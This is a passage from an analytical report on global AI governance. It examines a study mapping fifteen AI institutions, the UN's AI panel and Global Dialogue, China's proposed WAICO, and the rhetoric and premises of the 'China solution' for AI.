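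Nobody seems to have repeated the count since. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) still used the figure of seven countries but applied it to all significant initiatives at the time, although the UN had claimed it only for a sample. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) has a larger dataset of 734 AI initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations, but it counts policies, not memberships. A new count that included WAICO, which has 29 founding signatories, would probably be below 118 even if the G7 and the OECD had admitted no new members.

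Joining more organisations would not by itself make these states equal participants. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, poor education, poor digital infrastructure and a lack of access to decisions reinforce one another, which keeps countries dependent and excluded. The "AI divide" is the gap between countries that have AI models, chips and skills and those that lack them. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), most of the world's advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability are in the United States and China.

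### Fifteen institutions on one map

Guey and colleagues tried to chart who may join these bodies and what the bodies are for. Their draft dates from June 2026, so they coded WAICO from China's stated plans rather than the organization's founding agreement.

The sample consists of fifteen treaties, declarations, laws, strategies and organisations. Each had to cross borders, contain at least one explicit commitment on AI and be among the most prominent of its kind. The sample was also meant to cover four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, UN bodies, regional strategies from the Global South, and China's own initiatives.

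Next they coded how each one admits members. A "values-gated" body requires members to share certain political values, such as democracy or human rights. A "capability-gated" body admits states based on what they are able to do, a "regional" one admits them based on geography, and a "universal-open" one admits any state. In their results, they also gave BRICS and the Bletchley and Seoul summits a fifth label, "club", which their account of the method does not explain. A separate breadth score runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body.

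To measure what each body is for, they read its statement of purpose and scored its emphasis on seven families of principles at 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of the seven go into a single index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative result places a body on the side of rights and safety, and a positive one on the side of sovereignty and development. Another column shows, on a scale from 0 to 2, how much weight a body puts on closing the gap between rich and poor countries. The last scale, formalisation, runs from 0 to 5, with one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, its own funding, a decision-making procedure and a clear list of members.

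| Institution or text | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Open to all | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
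| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide (Southeast Asia) | Regional | 0.0 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Seoul summit declaration | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| OECD AI principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
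| G7 Hiroshima process | Values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

The index adds the scores for three principles and subtracts the scores for two others, rights and safety. Each score ranges from 0 to 1, so the lowest possible total is −2. The EU AI Act's total of −2.0 therefore requires full marks for rights and safety and zero for the other three principles: (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1).

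WAICO's +2.0 is harder to interpret. It could be 2 points for sovereignty, development and openness with none for rights or safety, but it could also be 2.5 minus 0.5, or 3 minus 1. In the last case, WAICO might have full marks for safety. Guey and colleagues clearly mean the UN's 0.0 to show a balance, since they describe the UN as combining a development agenda with a commitment to human rights, but a body that supported none of the five principles could also score 0.0.

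All eight Western and like-minded bodies have negative orientation scores, and none of the other seven does. Six of those seven get the top score for development, which no Western body gets. Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative are open to every state and lean strongly towards sovereignty and development, and the initiative is a statement with no organisation behind it. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap left by existing organisations and be the centre of a second pole in AI governance.

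### How well the map holds up

Four of the five authors are at Tsinghua and the fifth is in Rio de Janeiro. Their affiliations do not make their scores wrong, and they published the scores so that others could dispute them. They also wrote that WAICO had a grand purpose and almost no means of pursuing it, which an advocate might have left out. But they chose the two axes themselves, and on those axes WAICO looks much as Chinese officials describe it, as an open alternative to Western clubs. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether other coders would give the same scores.

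The claim of an empty space depends on a half-point difference in orientation scores. UNESCO's recommendation and China's 2023 initiative have the same scores for breadth and development, but UNESCO's orientation score is +1.0 and China's is +1.5. Guey and colleagues put the Chinese text inside the empty space and UNESCO's outside it, near the centre of the map. If a second coder gave UNESCO half a point more for sovereignty, or half a point less for rights, UNESCO's text would already be in that space.

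The formula contributes to this problem because three principles add to the score and only two subtract, so the scale runs from −2 to +3. A text that gave full weight to all five would score +1.0, the same as UNESCO's, and would appear to favour sovereignty and development even though it weighted the principles equally.

The index also scores safety and development as opposites, but a government can want both cheap access to AI and strict testing of the most powerful models. Guey and colleagues list "safety and controllability" among the principles of China's 2025 action plan, yet their formula lowers a body's score for emphasizing safety. If safety dropped out of the formula, the EU would move from −2.0 to −1.0 and WAICO would stay at +2.0 or rise. They would still be at least three points apart at opposite ends of the map, though the bodies between them might change places.

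The Bletchley summit does not fit easily with the idea that bodies concerned with safety admit only the like-minded. It scores −1.0, yet China attended and the declaration did not require participants to hold particular values. The summit was selective about its guests but did not require them to be democracies.

The choice of cases is also open to objections, some of which Guey and colleagues raise themselves. The most obvious omission is the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with nearly universal membership whose mandate focuses on closing the digital divide. They argue that it is a technical agency and would sit near the centre of the map with the other UN bodies. That may well be right, but they did not score it. They also put very different instruments on one scale. The EU's law scores 5 for formalisation because it has an apparatus to carry it out, and the Council of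 Europe's convention scores 4 although it is not in force.

WAICO's row is the most out of date. The founding agreement provides for a council, a secretariat and a budget, so its formalisation score of 1 no longer holds. Guey and colleagues had predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries that the Western-led bodies had left out, impose no values test, and have few members in common with the Global Partnership on AI. The prediction about the values test has held. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reports that the agreement opens membership to all states and lists no criteria, though WAICO's council must approve each application. Brazil and Serbia, however, had joined the Global Partnership before they signed the WAICO agreement, so the two groups are not entirely separate.

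Guey and colleagues describe WAICO as competitive regime creation, a term from a 2014 article by Julia Morse and Robert Keohane. The article also describes a second tactic, in which dissatisfied states take an issue to another existing body that suits them better. China has done both, since it has also pressed its case inside the UN. WAICO looks like a competitor to the Global Partnership and the G7, whose terms of entry China objects to. It looks much less like a competitor to the UN, because its agreement lists promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI as one of its functions.

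Guey and colleagues consider rivalry plausible, but they think the evidence best fits a role in which WAICO helps developing countries agree on a common position and then carry it into larger forums. WAICO's record is still too short to tell whether they are right.

### One central body or many

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international body for superintelligence modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Guterres soon supported the idea, according to Klein and Patrick's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Klein and Patrick expected a less tidy arrangement, with several institutions dividing the subject among them.

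Scholars were debating whether to centralise AI governance before ChatGPT was released. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared AI with older areas of international cooperation and found good arguments on each side. One organisation can have more political weight than a dozen small ones. It is also cheaper to take part in, because a government needs only one delegation. The saving matters most to the small and poor states that the UN found were outside the existing initiatives.

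However, a central body takes years to set up and can be hard to change afterwards, while AI changes within months. The Council of Europe's convention was still not in force two years after it opened for signature. A central body would also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because governments avoid burdensome rules, and rules that everyone accepts tend to require little. The AI Act is strict and applies in 27 countries, whereas China and the United States could both join the Bletchley Declaration because it required almost nothing of them.

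"Forum shopping", or taking a matter to whichever institution will treat it most favourably, has both harms and benefits. A government can use it to escape strict rules, which a central body might prevent, but it also gives a state whose concerns one institution ignores somewhere else to go. Separate institutions can also complement each other without a higher authority ordering them to, as when the OECD built its reporting framework to follow up the G7's code of conduct.

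Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of a central body would decide whether it was worth having, and that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to last and advised watching whether the separate initiatives organised themselves.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) favor expanding the existing network of governments and institutions instead of consolidating it. They argue that only a network can respond as quickly as AI develops. The argument about speed is persuasive for technical work such as testing models. It is weaker as an answer to exclusion, because a network gives most influence to the states with enough specialists to take part in all of it.

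New York University's Center on International Cooperation suggested a middle course before the UN's first dialogue on AI. Its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a single framework that would gather the existing initiatives, with annexes for governments to negotiate. The framework would include a common way to evaluate the most advanced models and would tie governance to fairer access to AI. Governments would keep their own regulatory systems and make them easier to combine. This might bring in more states than a treaty with all its duties in one text, though governments would still face hard bargaining over the annexes.

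Since 2020 the institutions of wealthy democracies have organised themselves fairly well, but there is less sign of this between them and China's institutions. Overlap does not have to cause trouble. According to *The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025), its effects depend on why states or other actors turn it into open conflict. By 2026 there were signs of such a conflict over AI. When The Next Web published *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, the US State Department had drafted but not sent a letter warning the 35 signatories of its own AI statement against "duplicative initiatives". A single central body would need both the US and China, and each is now gathering signatures for its own text.

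### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN has not tried to become the central body for AI governance. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus. The resolution set up two linked institutions, one to assess evidence about AI and the other to bring governments together to discuss it, and gave neither the power to make rules.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI provides the evidence. Its members serve in a personal capacity, independently of governments, companies and the UN, and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to a UN press release. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which reports every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its preliminary report, published a week before the governments met in Geneva, warned that existing safeguards cannot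 keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, the Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and takes place alongside other UN conferences in Geneva or New York, which spares small delegations an extra trip. All member states can take part, as can companies, researchers and civil society. Its mandate does not cover military AI. Before the first session, UN officials said the Dialogue was meant to connect existing initiatives, not replace them, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

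Governments and other participants wanted different things from the process. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in the first half of 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and manage AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first. This supports the view of Guey and colleagues that access to AI is a central issue for many states. It also suggests that the division between development and safety is partly one between governments and everyone else, which a map of governments' institutions cannot show.

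Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva session on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a figure of more than 170. The advisory body found that in 2024 only about 75 states belonged to any of the seven initiatives it sampled, so even by the UN's count, well over 80 of the delegations must have come from states that belonged to none.

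The main product of the two days was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN. They saw "emerging convergence" on four points, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. First, AI holds great promise if governments weigh its risks and countries build capacity as well as gain access. Second, gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential. Third, human rights, and above all the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. Fourth, no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

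The summary is the co-chairs' own reading of the discussion, and the delegations agreed less on human rights than it suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compared the delegations' statements. The statement by the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law.

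This resembles the divide that Guey and colleagues mapped, but some countries don't fit it. Japan, which led the G7's Hiroshima process, did not mention human rights either, and Uruguay is a developing country. The three lawyers who analysed the statements found more common ground on access to AI technology and the ability to set conditions on that access. They thought this theme was the most likely to lead to commitments. They also found that the statements contained very little about where governments might deal with dangers to peace and security.

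The panel's report and the Dialogue's participants both acknowledged a growing gap between what AI can do and the methods for managing its risks, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But the meeting set no limits on models and no duties for developers. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that the UN opened an AI Resource Hub on the second day. The UN's own AI work was dispersed among many agencies at the time.

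Magliveras argues that the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding rules on AI and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. He thinks the UN should have taken on the task, and that its failure explains why newcomers such as WAICO want to do so. He is right about the legal limits, but an open discussion is of some use to states that the earlier initiatives left out, and WAICO has not yet shown that it can write binding rules either.

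Ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that they organise the preparations around the panel's findings.

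## The phrase "China solution" and the argument behind it

China joined the consensus that created the UN's AI panel and dialogue in August 2025, and less than a year later it founded a separate organisation in Shanghai. Chinese officials and state media defend both steps with the same argument, which they often call the "China solution" (*Zhongguo fang'an*) for AI. The phrase predates China's first global AI principles by nine years. Chinese leaders had already applied it to diplomacy and to the design of whole societies, and it still carries some of those meanings.

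The phrase works like a *tifa*, the Chinese Communist Party's word for a set expression with a coded meaning. RAND, an American research organisation, has published an introduction to these terms. They follow their own rules within Party language and can baffle outsiders, but analysts who track them can learn about debates that the Party does not hold in public.

### From Berlin to Shanghai

Xi Jinping used the phrase in Berlin on 28 March 2014. In the Foreign Ministry's English text, *Speech by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2014), he promised to "offer the Chinese solution for improving global governance" but didn't say what the solution contained. He spent most of the speech reassuring his German audience that a richer China would be no threat, and complained that some people portrayed the country as Mephisto, the devil in Goethe's *Faust*.

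Two years later, at the Party's 95th anniversary on 1 July 2016, Xi told members that history had not ended and could not end, replying to the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who had suggested that liberal democracy might be the last form of government. Xi also used the phrase much more broadly than before. According to the bilingual text in *Speech by President Xi Jinping at a Ceremony Marking the 95th Anniversary*, he was confident that the Party and the people could offer "a Chinese solution to aid the exploration of a better social system".

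Within days of Xi's 2016 speech, a scholar at Yangzhou University's School of Marxism explained in Zhejiang Online (2016), a Chinese news site, that the phrase had begun in diplomacy, as a statement of China's responsibilities as a major country, and that its use for social systems was new. An early 2017 article by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrongly dates Xi's first use of the phrase to that speech. The mistake makes the phrase look as though it had been about rival political systems from the start.

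In October 2017 Xi combined the two meanings in his report to the Party's 19th congress, which the American think tank CSIS publishes in Chinese and English. He said China's path gave "a new option" to countries that wanted to develop faster and stay independent, and offered "Chinese wisdom and a Chinese approach" to the problems of humanity. By then state media were applying the phrase "China solution" to much of what China did abroad, including the Belt and Road programme and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded. The Lowy Institute's article calls this repackaging.

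Commentators later applied the phrase to AI. The Chinese text of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, reproduced in full in Backer (2024), *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance*, does not contain the words *Zhongguo fang'an* or even the word "China". The Chinese Social Sciences Network, a state academic site, used the phrase in 2024 when it introduced five essays on the initiative, crediting Xi with a Chinese solution and Chinese wisdom. After Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, reported in the agency's own words that China had "provided Chinese solutions for global AI governance".

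### Solution, proposal or approach

*Fang'an* is an ordinary Chinese word for a plan or scheme, such as one a committee might draft before a decision. English translations of it vary.

| Date | Occasion | Problem to be solved | English wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Xi's speech in Berlin | Global governance | "the Chinese solution" |
| July 2016 | Xi's speech on the Party's anniversary | The search for a better social system | "a Chinese solution" |
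| October 2017 | Xi's report to the Party congress | The problems facing humanity | "a Chinese approach" |
| July 2026 | Xinhua's report of Xi's Shanghai speech | Global AI governance | "Chinese solutions" |
| July 2026 | State television on the Shanghai conference | Global AI governance | "China's Proposal"; "China's solutions and wisdom" |

"Proposal" leaves other countries free to say no, whereas "solution" implies that China has already found the answer. "Approach" falls between the two in meaning. *"China's Proposal" Opens a New Chapter in Global AI Development and Governance* (2026), the English version of the state television item, uses two of the translations within a few paragraphs. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai published it.

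Chinese officials sometimes change an English translation because foreigners dislike it. Around 2017, the English version of Xi's slogan changed from "community of common destiny for mankind" to "community of shared future", while the Chinese stayed the same. The new version avoided associations with expansionist ideas of "co-prosperity", according to *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Party terms. Nobody has settled on one translation of *fang'an*, so it would be unwise to read a policy change into the choice between "solution" and "proposal" in any single text.

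The translation of another word, *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", matters more to AI policy. Huang noticed that earlier Chinese statements on AI had used "safety" in English, while the official English version of the 2023 initiative used "security". According to *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025), Xi's use of *anquan* covers national security as well as the proper working of a technology and the protection of its users. A foreign reader who sees "AI safety" in a Chinese text may therefore think of accidents and dangerous models, while the writer also means the stability of the state.

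### How it differs from a "China model"

"China solution" replaced the older terms "Beijing Consensus" and "China model", which foreign and Chinese writers had used for years to mean the mix of policies that had made the country grow. Bob Lee, chief writer of China Daily Asia Pacific, wrote in *What on Earth Is the "Chinese Solution"?* (2016) that the new phrase might sound odd but that China watchers would recognise the idea. The Yangzhou scholar preferred it because the older terms were vaguely defined. Yet the same article's definition of the "China solution", as a path, a body of theory and a set of institutions that together make up Chinese socialism, is hardly more precise.

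A model describes one country's development, while a "solution" addresses problems beyond China's borders. Other states would have to copy a model, but they could accept or reject a proposed solution without changing how they govern themselves.

On 1 December 2017, Xi told representatives of nearly 300 political parties that China would not import foreign models or export its own, and would "not ask other countries to copy the Chinese practice", according to the Belt and Road Portal's *Xi calls on world political parties to build community with shared future* (2017). The political scientist Zheng Yongnian, then at the National University of Singapore, pointed out that this promise acknowledged the existence of a Chinese model, according to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *China-United Front* (2017). An official commentary on the meeting, the Belt and Road Portal's *China willing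 to share, but not to export Chinese model*, said the model's success had made it impossible for the West to overlook.

Xi's promise rules out pressing other countries to imitate China, but China could still spread its methods by selling equipment, writing technical standards or training officials. The 2023 initiative is consistent with his promise, since it asks governments to respect one another's AI policies rather than adopt Chinese law.

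### Audiences at home and abroad

Chinese officials use the phrase "China solution" with several groups. Krivokhizh and Soboleva (2025) found that China uses international organisations and forums to win over foreign political elites who might support it, and uses narratives in the mass media and on social media to counter the idea of a "China threat" among the general public. China has promoted its AI programme largely in the first way, at the Belt and Road Forum, the UN and a summit of Pacific economies.

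In China, the phrase suggests that foreigners now look to the country for answers. Xi's 2016 and 2017 speeches were to Party audiences, and both placed the Chinese solution at the end of a story about national humiliation and recovery. The state television item of July 2026 used foreign guests to give a similar impression. Nicholas Dirks, who heads the New York Academy of Sciences, called China's progress deeply encouraging. Jason Slater of the UN Industrial Development Organization said that China's training offer matched his agency's aims. Neither is quoted as preferring the Chinese programme to any other, but the item's headline announced that "China's Proposal" had opened a new chapter.

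Some Chinese scholars found this kind of coverage embarrassing. David Kelly, research director of a consultancy in Beijing, collected their criticisms in 2017. Luo Jianbo of the Central Party School, which trains officials, objected to articles that cast China as the world's saviour and compared the mood to the boasts of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign of the 1950s. Kelly stresses that these critics were not dissidents and usually blamed the media or officials without naming Xi.

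For AI, the government has written separate documents for foreign and domestic audiences. Khodachek and Leksyutina (2026) point out in *Conflicting views* that the 2023 initiative and the 2025 action plan address other governments, whereas the domestic "AI+" directive sets the pace at which Chinese officials should spread AI through the economy. The two Russian scholars, who wrote for China Daily's think tank, see these documents as parts of a single design with an international and a domestic level. Having separate documents also allows the government to emphasise fairness between countries to foreign audiences, and growth and control at home.

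### The argument, step by step

The case is spread across several Chinese documents. The 2023 initiative supplies most of the principles, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 turns them into areas of work. *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper of 17 June from China's State Council Information Office, sets out China's view of the international order as a whole. Xi's speech in Shanghai a month later applied that view to AI. Together, these sources form an argument with five premises and a conclusion.

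1. AI should benefit every country.
2. A few states and companies now control it.
3. Some states stretch the idea of national security to deny others access.
4. Each state may choose its own rules for AI.
5. The United Nations should be the main forum for governing it.

Conclusion: China's programme is the fair one.

### AI for every country

Xi said in Shanghai that AI should drive "shared prosperity and common security". Few governments would disagree with that, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer China's programme to the G7's. Much of the 2023 initiative is equally vague. It calls for "agile governance" and for management of AI by tiers and categories, a phrase to which the editor of Huang's article added "whatever that means!" Biden's executive order, issued the same month, set the amount of computing above which companies had to report. The Chinese initiative sets no threshold and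 names no body to do the testing.

On development, though, China was more specific. In the initiative, it asked for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries, a stronger voice for developing ones, and aid to narrow the gap. According to *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026), the 2025 action plan covers capacity-building, technical exchanges, standards and the training of specialists. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, argues that healthcare, farming and disaster warning matter more immediately to many poorer countries than debates about frontier models. Xi gave figures in 2026, including 5,000 training places over five years. Vagueness is therefore a strong objection to China's proposals on AI risks but a weaker one to its offer on access.

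A deeper problem is that the premise concerns countries, not the people in them. An AI system could benefit a country by this measure while its government used the system against some of its own citizens. Backer's English version of the initiative, which he calls crude, mentions "respect for human rights and interests", but the Chinese words are *renlei quanyi*, the rights and interests of humankind. The standard Chinese term for human rights, *renquan*, does not appear in the initiative. Defenders can point to its clauses on privacy, bias and the lawful rights of all groups, but those clauses let each government decide what is lawful.

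### Control by a few

China objected to "technology monopoly" in 2023, and Xi said in 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He had used a similar image in 2016, when he promised the Party that China's own opening to the world was "not a solo act". In 2026 he was referring to another country, which he did not name.

The complaint has support outside China. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) reports that Guterres warned at the same event against leaving AI to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Xiao cites the view of the UN's scientific panel that the divide is no longer only about who has access to AI, but increasingly about who can shape its future.

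But China is one of the handful, alongside the United States, and the government of Ghana or Peru could reasonably group the two together. China's official reply is that it shares what it has. Xinhua reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models, which others can run and adapt without asking permission. Companies that keep their best models private don't allow this, so China can support its offer with more than speeches.

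But it answers only part of the complaint. Downloading a model lets someone use it but does not provide the chips, data or specialists needed to build the next one. If the divide is about the capacity to shape AI, as Xiao says, then a country that depends on Chinese models has gained a second supplier but still relies on others for its AI. China has also been less open at home than its initiative recommends. Around the time it called for open-source AI in 2023, its internet regulator blocked Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models.

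### National security and access to chips

In Shanghai, Xi asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He meant mainly American limits on selling advanced chips and the machines that make them. Qiao-Franco and van Beek trace these limits back to 2015, when the United States barred Intel and other companies from supplying high-end chips to Chinese supercomputing laboratories. Later, under American pressure, the Dutch government restricted ASML's exports of chip-making equipment.

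Governments that restrict chips reply that the danger is real. The same processors can train a model for medicine or for weapons, and the Dutch cited possible uses that threaten national security or human rights. Xi's sentence depends on some way to tell a proper security measure from an overstretched one, and Xinhua's account of the speech gives none. Chinese policy itself takes a very broad view of security. In one of the 2024 essays that Backer translates, the Chinese researcher Lang Ping recommends basing AI governance on the "overall national security concept", which treats security as the condition for everything else.

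Lang's essay suggests a partial test for when a restriction is overstretched. She distinguishes objective risks, which exist regardless of who assesses them, from subjective ones, which depend on how capable a country feels of dealing with them. On that basis, a restriction would be overstretched if it responded to a government's anxiety about a rival rather than a danger it could demonstrate. Lang does not apply the idea to chips, and officials would still disagree over the evidence, but they would have a specific question to argue about. Xiao concedes that every country has legitimate security concerns and claims only that excessive barriers raise costs, slow innovation and create new divides. This position is easier to defend than Xi's because it accepts that some controls may be justified.

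Critics also say the premise serves China's interests, and it plainly does. Huang argued in 2023 that Beijing was courting developing countries while fighting restrictions that hurt its industry, which was falling behind on the most advanced systems. Qiao-Franco and van Beek say one practical goal of China's AI diplomacy is to escape isolation and constraints on development. They report that many Chinese experts recommend seeking partners in the Global South because the West has been unwilling to cooperate.

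China's argument can be self-interested and still sound. Small states also want access to chips, and a rule against arbitrary denial would protect them whatever China's reasons for proposing it. China's motives matter more for judging how long the offer will last. Governments that depend on Chinese openness need to know whether it would continue if China became the leader in AI and had more to lose by sharing. So far, the only evidence comes from years in which openness served China's interests.

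### Each state's own rules

In the initiative, China asks companies that sell AI abroad to "strictly abide by the laws of other countries". It also opposes using AI to manipulate opinion, spread false information or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". Huang noted that China had made sovereignty a separate principle. In its position paper the previous year, China had only asked for regulation suited to each country's conditions.

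The most serious objection here concerns censorship. A chatbot that answered questions about a banned protest could count as interference in a country's social order, and the offended government would decide whether it did. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese Discourse Power* (2022) describes the international order China wants as one that "privileges state sovereignty over civil liberties". On this account, China pursues that order by promoting its own norms and technical standards and by offering affordable digital infrastructure, especially in the Global South.

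China's defenders can point out that democracies also demand that foreign companies follow their rules. The EU's AI Act binds American companies that sell in Europe, and European officials would object strongly if a foreign supplier ignored it. The right to set conditions may be a small country's only leverage over a giant company, and delegations at the UN's Geneva dialogue agreed more on this than on human rights. Backer also treats the EU, the United States and China alike, as powers that each promote their own framework abroad.

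This reply successfully defends a government's right to make rules, but not every rule it makes, and the censorship objection is about the rules themselves. Under the EU's law, courts can strike down what officials do. A principle of sovereignty without any minimum standard protects governments equally, whether or not they have such courts. China did accept such a standard in 2021, when it signed the UNESCO recommendation, which calls for an end to mass surveillance. Huang notes that the pledge would have banned China's own practices.

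The premise also makes common rules harder to agree on. Lang writes that AI policy is essentially a sovereign matter and, in the same passage, that effective global governance needs a unified standard. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the initiative deals with this tension by relying on consensus and gradual progress, so each state decides how quickly it gives anything up.

### The United Nations as the main forum

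In 2023, China offered to support discussions on an international AI institution within "the United Nations framework". The 2026 white paper extends this principle to world affairs. According to Xinhua (2026), it describes a world in which "the law of the jungle" is undermining international law, and bases China's answer on the UN Charter and on letting more of the Global South be heard. The paper expands on the Global Governance Initiative, a broader set of principles that Xi announced in September 2025.

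The UN is easy to defend on grounds of membership, since developing countries have a majority there but not in the G7 or the OECD. Huang pointed out that this also suits China, which can expect support from many of them. But WAICO is not a UN body. *China Today* calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation. If the UN should be the main forum, China needs to explain why it put so much effort into another one.

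In Khodachek and Leksyutina's sympathetic account, China wants to strengthen the existing institutions, and regional bodies can support the UN by trying out forms of cooperation. WAICO's founding agreement commits it to promote convergence with the UN's work, and Guterres spoke at the conference where Xi announced WAICO. A government can, without contradiction, prefer the UN for general discussion and use a smaller body for practical work, as the G7's members do with the OECD. But then China can no longer object to other groups merely because they are outside the UN. It has to argue instead that they exclude countries on political grounds, which is a narrower and better objection.

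### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if all five premises are true, it does not follow that China's programme is the fair one. Other programmes could fit them just as well, such as the UN's own dialogue or a network of African states that bought chips together. The premises count against a closed club that denies technology to outsiders, but Chinese commentary tends to mention only one of the many alternatives to such a club. *China Today*, for example, calls Xi's four main points "a coherent alternative" to zero-sum rivalry, as though the choice were between the two.

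The conclusion needs a comparison, which Khodachek and Leksyutina make only in part. They contrast China's emphasis on open participation with an American programme that gives trusted research communities and allies access to advanced AI. They compare the two governments' published aims but say little about what either has delivered. They also do not compare China's programme with those of the EU or the UN, against which it would be harder to show that China's is fairer.

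### What changed between 2023 and 2026

China went from making suggestions in October 2023 to announcing an organisation in July 2026. Xi took up Li Qiang's proposal for WAICO on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea. He was the first top Chinese leader to present it at a multilateral summit, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). In 2023 China had spoken of discussing an international body inside the UN, but it then built one outside the UN, which was a larger change than any in the principles.

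The emphasis has also shifted from risk towards development. In one of the 2024 essays Lang called preventing risk the initiative's main purpose, and another contributor, Li Yan, wrote of balancing security with development. By 2026 Xiao described an approach that did not treat governance "solely as a matter of risk control" and praised another Chinese initiative for putting development at its centre. These are individual scholars, not the government, so their views are weak evidence on their own. But Xi's concrete promises in Shanghai were also about training, applications and weather warnings, while his requests on risk, that AI should remain secure and under human control, repeated the language of 2023.

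China now frames its complaint in more historical terms. In 2023 it objected to monopolies, coercive measures and exclusive groups. In 2026 Xi spoke of preventing a "new historical injustice" in AI, which invites formerly colonised countries to see chip controls as part of a long pattern. The complaint predates 2023. Qiao-Franco and van Beek date China's campaign for equal benefits from AI to around 2019, and in its Geneva position paper of November 2022 China had already denounced the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology.

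China's official description of its own position in AI has also changed. Xinhua now calls the country a global leader and values its core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion) in 2025. A country that is behind can argue for equal access on its own behalf, but a leader has to present equal access as generosity, and other governments will judge the leader by what it gives.

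References to the UN have become less clear. Xinhua reports that Xi's Shanghai speech called for recognition of the UN's "important role", while *China Today* describes that part of the speech as recognising its "central role". The difference may only reflect a translator's choice, but "important" better suits a government that has just founded its own organisation.

### Three claims in one phrase

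Saying that China offers a "solution" for AI implies that China has a proposal, that the proposal is good, and that China should lead. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

In 2014 Xi offered a "China solution" without saying what it contained, and a sceptic could have called it a slogan. For AI there are now published principles, an action plan and an organisation with a founding agreement. Foreign critics who dismiss the whole programme as propaganda overlook this.

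Whether the proposal is good depends on its premises and its results. The premise about unequal control is the best supported, since the UN and many developing countries share it. The premise about national security needs a test that Xi has not supplied, and the one about sovereignty leaves individuals unprotected. Praise from foreign leaders at a Chinese conference is weak evidence that the proposal is good, because guests can easily offer praise out of courtesy.

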